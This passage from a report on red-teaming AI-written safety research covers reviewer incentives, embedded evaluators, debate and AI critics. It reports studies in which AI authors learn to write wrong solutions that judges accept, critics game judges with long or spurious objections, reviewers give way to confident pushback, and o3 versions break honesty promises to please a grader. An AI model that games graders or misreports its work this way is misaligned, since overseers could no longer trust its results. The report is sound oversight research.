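The project published its first review in May 2024. Russ Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa and found only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation that estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the dataset. Hussey praised this attitude, and the project aims to make it more common. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues also want to estimate whether the benefits of paying for error detection exceed the costs, but one review with minor findings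 is not enough evidence to do that.

ERROR has also struggled to find reviewers, even though it pays more than the Red Team Challenge did. Reviewers need more technical skill than many authors have and must have no conflict of interest with the authors they review. Those who qualify are often doctoral students or postdocs, and Hussey told Nature that criticising a senior researcher could put them in a difficult position. A fee of a few thousand francs would not make up for damage to their careers. Hussey has begun teaching a course on error detection to enlarge the pool of reviewers, but training does not remove the career risk.

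Publication is another possible reward, and it might appeal to junior researchers, who often need publications more than a one-off fee. But it could distort what they report if reviews that describe dramatic errors are easier to publish than careful checks that turn up little. A programme can avoid this by promising to publish every competent review, whatever its findings.

Safety researchers at an AI company may face a similar career risk if the author of a flawed result might later manage them. Some would be safer if the red team reported findings under a collective name, though the organiser would still need to know who found what to pay bonuses and score planted errors.

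### Keeping reports honest

The Red Team Challenge received nearly six reports for each issue that Arslan recognised. Some of the other reports may have been duplicates, because he counted only unique issues. But the ratio shows that a red team can give the arbiter a lot of sorting to do even when its members gain no money from their findings. If they could keep the bonuses, they would have more reason to report every doubt, split one flaw into several and exaggerate how severe the flaws are.

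A deduction for rejected findings discourages this. Suppose a valid finding earns $700 and a reviewer has an objection with a 20% chance of being valid. Without a deduction, reporting it brings in $140 on average. If each rejected finding costs the reviewer *p* dollars, it is worth reporting only when

0.2 × 700 > 0.8 × p

so any deduction above $175 makes the reviewer better off staying silent. The organiser may not want that. A 20% chance that the central safety argument is wrong deserves a few hours of someone's time, whereas a 20% chance of a typing error in an appendix does not. The deduction should therefore be small for objections to critical claims, or reviewers could file doubts separately, for no bonus and no penalty. Developers face the same choice when they set reward rules for AI reviewers.

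Financial markets can create a very strong incentive to search for flaws. *Bounty Hunters for Science* (Said, 2025) describes how short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, paid the scientist who uncovered misconduct behind an Alzheimer's drug. Said writes about fraud, but the same incentive could uncover honest mistakes. However, short sellers can also profit from a false alarm if the market believes it. A red team's pay should therefore depend on the arbiter's ruling, not on whether the project loses funding or misses its release date.

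### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An organiser can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal, whatever he or she privately believes. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested this in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, a laboratory study of groups working on a business decision. Some groups used a devil's advocate. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions. The rest worked towards agreement.

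Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than seeking consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. An organiser who judges a red team by how happy everyone is afterwards may therefore get rid of a useful one.

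*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a member played one of three versions of devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate did. This may be because people do not feel obliged to reconsider their views when they know the critic is playing a part.

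The two results are compatible, because Schweiger and colleagues compared an assigned critic with no organised conflict. An assigned critic seems to be better than none, and a sincere critic seems to be better than an assigned one. An organiser could privately ask the candidates which claims they doubt, then assign each claim to someone who already thinks it may be false. This takes almost no effort. If nobody doubts a claim, two reviewers could argue for rival explanations of the same result. This would use the part of dialectical inquiry that helped with assumptions.

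In both experiments, people discussed a decision together, and the critic's influence depended on how the others reacted. A red team that searches through code and data has a different task. If someone reruns the honesty test under a neutral folder name and the score falls by 12 points, it doesn't matter whether that person sincerely doubted the test. Sincerity probably matters more when the dispute is about whether the test measures honesty at all, because no single rerun settles the question and the author has to take the objection seriously. A sincere critic can also become attached to an objection, so the arbiter is needed whether or not the critic is sincere.

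### Who employs the red team and who can block its report

A reviewer with a well-designed bonus may still hold back criticism if the author's manager decides on the reviewer's next contract, and an honest report does no good if that manager can keep it from the people who need it. AI companies have recently had to settle these issues for embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. They mainly assess models and safeguards rather than review research between rounds, but they also depend on the organisation they examine.

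Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sets out a standard for independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company had begun to give METR staff access similar to employees'. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

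On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce explained their terms in some detail. Apollo's appear at length in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares both sets of terms with Anthropic's terms for METR.

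| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Narrowly defined items; no veto over findings | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
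| What the evaluators can say about the limits | They can publicly question redactions | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions | They will list refused requests and can say whether restrictions affected their conclusions |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. But unpaid evaluators still depend on companies for access, and the companies choose whom to invite back. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access. Depending on access gives evaluators an incentive to soften their reports, though there is no evidence that any have done so.

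Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic's position had apparently changed three days later. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

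METR's study of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded arrangement, shows how a right to redact can affect published findings. The study was heavily redacted, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. METR also reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so the company did not suppress this unfavourable conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others speed up AI development.

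In a red-team round, who sees the full report matters more than what is redacted from the public version. The people who decide whether the next round may start need every finding and its evidence. Under Transluce's agreement, which is a useful model, its complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. A research organisation could similarly have the red team report directly to whoever approves the next round, and let the author reply to the report but not edit it.

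Funding the red team from outside the author's department would also help. Elson wants research funders to pay for ERROR's reviews, because funders lose money on wrong results and miss the chance to fund something better. By the same logic, the team that will build on a result could pay for the review, since it loses most if the result is wrong. But that team may share the author's deadline, so someone else should decide whether to skip a review.

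Restrictions on what a red team may examine are harder to fix than redactions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving members of the assessment teams and choosing which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support both points for at least some assessors. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

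In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that conversations with employees matter because employees tell outside researchers what they are missing. Von Arx also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

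A red team's scope can also leave out the most important question. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests, which is close to what a red-team round would do, but only for evaluations that OpenAI selected. Even the unredacted report that the board committee reads will not cover flaws in the other evaluations. The organiser of a red-team round should therefore let the red team add claims and files to its own assignment, and should record every refused request.

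## AI red-teamers against AI authors

Once AI agents write most of the research, people will not be able to red-team every round, because qualified reviewers are scarce and a careful review takes a day or more. AI reviewers, which researchers usually call critics, take minutes or hours and have no careers to risk by criticizing a senior colleague. A critic can be the model that wrote the research, a separate copy of it, a model from another developer, or one side in a debate before a judge.

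### An author that reviews its own work

Self-review takes the least work because the author already knows the code, the data and the experiments it abandoned. But the author also brings every assumption behind the work to the review. Fei and colleagues diagnosed 800 automated research runs in which agents were supposed to review their own reports before delivering them. When these reviews went wrong, they were nearly always too lenient. In 502 runs, the agent let a fatal error through. Only three runs contained a possible case of an agent inventing an error, all borderline.

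Some agents criticised a minor point and did not question the main one. One agent had calculated a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) with a formula that counted one factor twice. It got 23%, but the standard formula gives roughly 8% to 14%. In its self-review, the agent praised this calculation as the strongest part of the paper and criticised an interpretation it had already hedged.

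Similarly, the agent mentioned earlier never questioned a claim it took from another paper, that a study of heredity had closed off an open question by how it arranged and drew its material. The agent had listed rival explanations, including the authority of the institution behind the study and a sample that grew from 709 to 2,820, but in its self-review it asked only how readers had received the study's diagrams. A hostile reviewer would have started by asking whether the agent was just repeating its source.

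In a run about batteries, the agent read a paper on diagnosing wear from voltage curves and noted that the method worked. It then chose to study a different question, how operating conditions affect wear. When it reviewed its own work, it found fault with one secondary result but never considered whether it was answering the right question.

More commonly, an agent writes down a serious flaw and delivers the conclusion anyway. Fei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having software refuse such a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. That would not help in these cases, where the agent never questioned the premise, because it has written down no flaw for the software to act on and someone else has to raise the doubt.

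### A second copy or a different model

A fresh copy of the author's model understands the subject as well as the author does but has not spent hours on the draft, and the organiser can withhold the author's reasons for its choices. However, the copy has the same weights as the author, so it will probably take the same premises for granted.

A model from another developer was trained differently, so it may catch errors that a copy of the author model would miss. But it may be weaker or unfamiliar with the author's tools, and the organiser may have to send confidential files to a competitor to use it. It may also share the author's habits. Fei and colleagues found that the common failures were largely the same in all eight combinations of model and agent software they tested.

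Much of the evidence on separate critics comes from programming, where running the code shows whether the advice helped. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code written by other models. Later work suggests that a critic can be much smaller than the author. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics on examples from a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6. The critics pointed out errors and gave general advice on strategy, but did not write the solution. With their help, six coding agents solved 5.6% to 16.0% more of the problems in a standard benchmark.

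A stronger author may gain less from a well-chosen critic. *A-ProS* (2026) paired GPT-4 and GPT-5 with critics from three other developers on programming contest problems. The choice of critic changed the number of problems solved by up to 22.6% for GPT-4 but only 5.9% for GPT-5. The critics ranked in the same order for both authors, so a critic's general quality seems to have mattered more than its fit with a particular author.

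A critic can also make the work worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) examined automated searches for good machine-learning set-ups, where each search keeps the best result so far. The searches tolerated a critic's random mistakes, but consistent mistakes in one direction did damage, presumably because they kept steering the search away from good options. More capable critics did less harm, but no level of capability made a critic safe for every task.

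A critic that is a copy of the author is a particular concern, because its mistakes are likely to point in the same direction as the author's. The recommended precaution is to compare a run that uses the critic with one that has the same budget but no critic. In a red-team trial, an organiser could give some authors the critic's findings and others only the same extra time, then compare how many planted errors remain in each group's work.

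### When a critic should report a doubt

An AI critic's reward is a number in a training process that makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose a valid finding earns *v*, a rejected one costs *c*, and silence earns nothing. Let *p* be the critic's confidence that a flaw is real. As with the deduction for human reviewers, a report pays only if pv exceeds (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (v + c)

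The critic should therefore report a doubt when its confidence exceeds 50% if *c* equals *v*, or 20% if *c* is a quarter of *v*.

In a hypothetical project, the critic has 100 suspicions: ten at 90% confidence, ten at 60%, twenty at 30% and sixty at 10%. If its confidence is accurate, 27 of them are real flaws.

| Penalty for a rejected finding | Critic reports above | Valid findings | False alarms | Suspected flaws left unreported |
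|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reward | 50% | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| A quarter of the reward | 20% | 21 | 19 | 6 |
| A nineteenth of the reward | 5% | 27 | 73 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% uncovers six more flaws and adds fourteen false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake sets the project back. If a false alarm takes one day to dismiss and a missed flaw takes twenty days to repair later, any suspected flaw with more than a 1/21 (about 5%) chance of being real is worth reporting. Changing the threshold does not help catch flaws the critic never suspected.

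The self-reviews that Fei and colleagues studied produced hardly any false alarms, which suggests that those agents could have reported many weaker doubts before wasting much of anyone's time. A critic can make an agent more cautious about reporting faults, which may be the wrong direction for safety research. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs that scan code for faults, and a critic told it about false alarms and missed faults. Without the critic, the agent's programs caught more real faults but raised more false alarms. When the critic reported a missed fault, it was right 61% of the time.

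### What the arbiter's mistakes do to the reward

The calculation so far assumes that the arbiter is always right. Suppose instead that the arbiter confirms a share *s* of the real flaws reported and, by mistake, a share *f* of the false ones. The chance that a finding earns the reward is then

ps + (1 − p)f

If *t* stands for the threshold c / (v + c), and *s* is larger than *f*, the critic gains by reporting when

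p > (t − f) / (s − f)

A good arbiter changes the critic's threshold only slightly. If *s* is 90%, *f* is 10% and the intended threshold is 20%, the critic reports any objection it thinks is more than 12.5% likely to be right. If the arbiter is right only 60% of the time, about as often as the best model agreed with experts in the TASTE test, *f* is 40%. Every objection then has at least a 40% chance of success, and the critic needs only a 20% chance to benefit from reporting it, so it benefits from reporting everything, including objections it knows are false.

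The opposite problem arises with flaws that are real but hard to prove. If the arbiter confirms only 40% of them, and the penalty for a rejected objection equals the reward for a confirmed one, a critic loses on average by reporting such a flaw even when it is certain the flaw is real. Training would teach it not to raise the hard-to-supervise judgements that ordinary reviewers miss. Cutting the penalty to a quarter of the reward would help. If the arbiter confirmed 10% of false objections of this kind, the critic would then report a flaw whenever it was more than 33% confident that the flaw was real.

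*ExecuCritic* (2026) rewards the critic based on what happens when someone runs the code, which is the obvious way to avoid the arbiter's mistakes. The researchers saw no reward hacking, and the number of remaining errors dropped in all seven categories. The largest reductions were in mistakes with software libraries and interfaces (34%) and in crashes and type or numerical errors (28% each). However, the method needs a test that a computer can run for every training task. An organiser could use it to train a critic to find broken code or leaked data, but not to judge whether a measure of honesty captures honesty, because no such test can settle that.

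### Debate as a training game

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, a person or a weaker model picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one against an equally able opponent, and that the judge could follow the one disputed step without understanding everything else.

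In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult maths problems. An author wrote a solution, a critic wrote a short criticism, and a weaker model that never changed judged whether the author's answer was right. The author and critic were the same model with different instructions. The judge voted eight times. The author's reward was *r*, the share of votes it won, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

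Without a critic, the author soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and did not fall afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because in research nobody has the correct answers and could tell when to stop training before accuracy began to fall. The result also shows that a critic with the author's weights can be useful if training rewards it for opposing the author.

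The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, the criticisms kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every case because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated objection. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably game the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the AI authors became more accurate but the critics learned to win with spurious objections.

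The scoring rule helps explain this. A critic that receives 1 − *r* gets almost no reward for admitting that a correct solution is correct, so it always gains by attacking. Under the reporting rule, a critic can stay silent without penalty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly uses a critic that works more like a verifier than an advocate. It also cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game in which debate had the highest success rate, although success rates fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

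### Who judges the debate

Debate appears to help human judges more reliably than AI ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main comparison, people chose the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When they instead questioned a single AI expert who argued for an assigned answer, their accuracy did not improve. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that also found judges less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate, when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

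An arbiter who hears only the author's account of a disputed finding is in a similar position to someone with a single adviser, which supports letting the red team answer as well. But 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and these judges were not experts. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels, the opposite happened. An organiser who lets an AI panel discuss a finding before voting should therefore avoid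 using only copies of one model.

### Evidence that a debate cannot add up

A debate works best when a conclusion depends on a chain of steps and the critic can point to the faulty step. A known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one, even if both suspect it exists. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a newer set of rules, prover-estimator debate, with progress on this problem.

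Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, raise a different objection. An overall safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are linked, rather than following a chain of deductions. In the earlier example of ten papers that share a theory, an author could rightly win a debate about each paper because each is correct within its scope. The combined estimate would still be far too confident, and existing debate rules don't handle the combining step well.

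Breaking the assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that require judgement. For example, experts could reasonably disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about agent N+1, and a wrong answer would undermine any assessment that relied on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

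An organiser can avoid some of this by listing "these ten papers are independent" as a claim for the critic to attack. The critic could then report the papers' shared theory as a finding, which is much easier than estimating the probability of scheming. The arbiter would still have to decide how likely the theory is to be wrong and how many papers would fall with it. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Drawing the map also requires judgement. Comparing papers two at a time is not enough, because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are.

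### When authors learn what reviewers accept

Authors and critics adapt to each other. A critic that finds real flaws pushes authors towards better work, but authors can also learn to satisfy the critic without being right. Liu and colleagues model how this can persist. In their game, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to be accepted, and reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgements based on surface signs of quality. Both groups gradually shift towards whichever option rewards them more.

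Let *y* be the share of reviews that are quick and *x* the share of authors who aim for acceptance. Aiming for acceptance has an advantage of α + βy over exploration, and quick reviewing has an advantage of γ + κx over careful checking. The first advantage grows with *y* because quick reviewers reward work that looks acceptable, and the second grows with *x* because more of that work leaves less time for careful checking.

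In an example with invented numbers, authors gain −10 + 25y by aiming for acceptance instead of working carefully, where y is the share of reviews that are quick. Reviewers gain −6 + 10x by reviewing quickly instead of carefully, where x is the share of authors who aim for acceptance. Aiming for acceptance therefore benefits authors once more than 40% of reviews are quick, and quick reviewing benefits reviewers once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance. A community that starts with 30% acceptance-seeking authors and 20% quick reviews moves to careful work on both sides. Under the same rules, one that starts at 80% and 70% ends with no careful work, and nobody in it can gain by changing alone.

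With the same numbers, a weak reform can fail. Suppose everyone has settled into the bad habits, and the organiser pays reviewers two more units for careful checking. Quick reviewing still has an advantage of −8 + 10, or 2, so nothing changes. If the organiser pays five more units instead, the advantage is −1, reviewers return to careful checking, and authors eventually follow. Liu and colleagues find that audits can work the same way, and that even temporary support can have a lasting effect if it moves the community far enough.

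The model is not based on data, and it describes a large community in which nobody sets the terms for everyone. In a red-team programme, one organiser can set the rewards for both sides from the start, which should make the bad outcome easier to avoid. But training can change AI authors and critics much faster than people change their habits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and records and found less direct evidence of how authors adapt to new controls than of how people game AI reviews. They warn that fixed tests can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors can study its responses. The way a paper is presented can also mislead AI reviewers.

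### Critics that give way

A critic that finds a real flaw can still fail when the author replies. In an experiment in Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *When AI reviews science*, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each model then received a confident reply that disputed its criticisms but contained no new evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.42 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 for GPT 5.1), and none fell. Rejected papers gained as much as the best ones. The article gives the share of papers with higher scores as 81% in one place and 89% in another.

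Half a point is a modest change, and the experiment measured overall scores. A specific finding backed by a rerun should be harder to argue away. The risk is greater when the finding is that a test measures the wrong thing, because the red-teamer has no number to cite.

Authors need to be able to reply to critics so they can correct misunderstandings. In the maths experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that letting the author answer the critic in an extra round made up for a weaker judge. A better rule than banning replies would let a critic withdraw a finding only if the author cites a file, a result or an argument that was not in the original paper. The arbiter could also see the critic's first version of the finding. Nobody has tested either measure in a red-team round. In the code-scanning study, the agent can contest a wrong verdict, but a single critic handles the dispute. The researchers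 suggest using separate critics for false alarms and missed faults, which would have to agree before sending the agent a correction.

### Training that teaches models to please a grader

An AI author may do good work because it is trying to be right or because it expects a grader to check. The two motives look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader.

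The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that targeted capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat its tests raised its average shift towards what the grader rewards from 33 points to 86.

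Released models get safety training, so these figures do not show how often they would behave this way. But the trend matters for any plan to train AI authors against a red team. If the red team always reruns the code but never questions the choice of metric, an author that has learned to pass its review would write code that reproduces perfectly and choose whichever metric is convenient.

Critics face the same pressure, because an arbiter grades them. A critic trained on the arbiter's verdicts may learn to raise the objections the arbiter tends to confirm. An organiser can check some findings later by experiment and base part of the critic's reward on the results. It also makes sense to keep one critic's findings out of all training, so that authors cannot adapt to that critic.

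Højmark and colleagues' method could test directly whether AI authors adjust their work to what they expect the red team to check. An organiser could train one copy of an AI author on documents stating that the red team examines metrics closely, and another on documents stating that it looks only at code. If the first copy chose clearly better metrics, the author would be adjusting its work in this way, and a red-team report that found no problems would be poor evidence about anything the red team does not usually inspect. Some models recognise this kind of set-up as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluator wants to see, which limits the method. Training the belief into the model, rather than stating it in the instructions, is meant to make that less likely.

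## How many flaws adversarial review finds that ordinary review misses

A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same work, containing known errors. One group would read it for quality, and the other would try to show that it is wrong. Nobody should be in both groups, because they would remember what they noticed the first time. The groups also need the same files and the same amount of time. Suppose four hours of reading turns up 30% of the errors, and four more hours turns up 30% of the rest. Eight hours then turns up 51%, so a red team with eight hours would look much better than ordinary reviewers with four, even if its instructions made no difference. The test should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by objecting to every sentence.

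Nobody appears to have tested how many flaws adversarial review finds that ordinary review misses. The Red Team Challenge, for instance, had no ordinary reviewers for comparison. Researchers have instead measured how many errors ordinary reviewers catch, and how many more errors AI reviewers catch when given detailed instructions rather than a simple request.

If a plain review catches a share *d* of the known errors and a more demanding one catches a larger share *e*, the demanding review must have caught at least

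(e − d) / (1 − d)

of the errors that the plain one missed. This is a minimum because it assumes that the demanding review also caught everything the plain one did. If it missed some of those errors, it must have found more new ones to reach *e*. In the earlier model of latent flaws, this share determined how many flaws remained in the long run, and the numbers there assumed a red team that caught half of what ordinary reviewers missed.

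### Errors planted for journal reviewers

In two trials, researchers sent journal reviewers manuscripts with planted errors. In Godlee and colleagues (1998), 221 reviewers found an average of 2 out of 8 weaknesses, and 16% found none. In Schroter and colleagues (2008), 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of 9 major errors, and training improved this only modestly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarises both results.

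The average detection rates were therefore 25% and 29%. Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each caught a random quarter of the errors, together they would catch about 58%. Real reviewers tend to notice the same things, so the true figure is probably lower.

Training had only a small effect on the detection rate, so an organiser can't simply train ordinary reviewers instead of running a red team. Training tells reviewers what to look for, but it doesn't give them more time or a reason to keep searching. The trials don't show whether either of these would help more than training.

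### 357 errors in 30 papers

AI reviewers make controlled comparisons much easier, because an experimenter can change the instructions and keep everything else the same. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, at most one of each type: a misreported citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a general problem such as a contradiction between methods and results.

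The errors came in three severities. A subtle numerical error changed a count in a table from 47,279 to 47,269. A clear one changed a program's running time from 4 minutes to 6, although the same sentence still described the program as 200 times faster than a method that took 13 hours. A blatant one changed 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract, while the rest of the paper still described 14.

Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. Six were single calls to a model, one for each pairing of three models with two sets of instructions. Two were versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run programs and download papers. Three were publicly available reviewing systems, and the last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built. A panel of three AI judges from different developers decided whether each review identified each error. A human who checked the panel's decisions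 on one paper agreed with 127 out of 132. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the human rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

The two versions of Claude Code provide the cleanest comparison because they used the same model and tools. One received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other received nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. The detailed instructions raised the detection rate from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning.

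In astrophysics, the plain review caught 51 of the 177 errors and the detailed review caught 108, so it caught at least 57 (45%) of the 126 errors that the plain review missed. In machine learning, the plain review caught 62 of the 180 errors and the detailed review caught 132, so it caught at least 70 (59%) of the 118 that the plain review missed.

### What the instructions changed

With the one-sentence request, Claude Code read the paper and replied. It could run code but wrote no programs, and it did worse than a single call to the same model without tools. With the detailed instructions, it typically took nine steps per review, and it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts in the astrophysics runs. Its detection rate for numerical errors in astrophysics rose from 42.2% to 91.1%, and for mathematical errors from 19.0% to 71.4%.

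Even with the instructions, it did not use every tool. It never downloaded the cited papers and caught only 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which always retrieves the papers it checks claims against, caught 46.7%. Retrieval made no clear difference in machine learning, apparently because the models already knew much of the literature. In iterative research, the most important citations are often to work from the previous round, which is probably too recent to be in a model's training data. An organiser should therefore require an AI red team to open the earlier papers, because giving it access may not be enough.

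Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word checklist that named the four types of error with brief examples. The table shows the share of errors each reviewer detected, with its false-positive rate in brackets.

| Reviewer and field | One sentence | Short checklist | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, astrophysics | 28.8% (7.4%) | 53.1% (16.7%) | 61.0% (3.5%) |
| Claude Code, machine learning | 34.4% (7.4%) | 66.7% (12.0%) | 73.3% (6.8%) |
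| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% (5.9%) | 65.9% (10.9%) | 72.2% (11.5%) |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% (9.2%) | 76.1% (21.4%) | 81.1% (13.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% (3.5%) | 48.9% (21.4%) | 51.1% (22.7%) |

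The short checklist gave Claude Code at least three-quarters of the improvement in both fields. In astrophysics, the checklist also more than doubled the false-positive rate, while the full instructions halved it. Telling a reviewer what to look for seems to produce most of the extra detections, and explaining how to check a suspicion seems to remove many of the false positives.

In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from the full instructions. With the one-sentence request, it already caught 80.0% of the numerical errors and 73.8% of the mathematical ones. Of the 70 errors it missed, 35 were citation errors, which are hard to find without opening the cited papers, and it could not open them in a single call. In machine learning, where its knowledge of the literature was better, the full instructions doubled its detection rate for citation errors from 28.9% to 57.8% and raised its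 overall rate by 17 points. In astrophysics, it caught more errors with the short checklist than with the full instructions, but its false-positive rate was five times as high. The longer instructions may have made its reporting more selective.

### Two reasons to discount the gain

In astrophysics, a Claude Code review with full instructions cost about five times as much as one with the single-sentence instruction ($1.73 against $0.33) and took 8.7 minutes instead of 1.4. A fairer comparison would pool the findings of five single-sentence reviews, which the benchmark does not do. If each review missed errors independently, the five together would catch about 82% of the errors, more than the review with full instructions did. The true figure would be lower because five runs of one model would miss many of the same errors.

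The single calls are closer to an equal-effort comparison, since the full instructions raised their average cost only from $0.45 to $0.55 per paper. With those instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 still caught at least 26% of the astrophysics errors it had previously missed, and at least half of the machine learning errors. Extra effort therefore probably explains only part of the gain.

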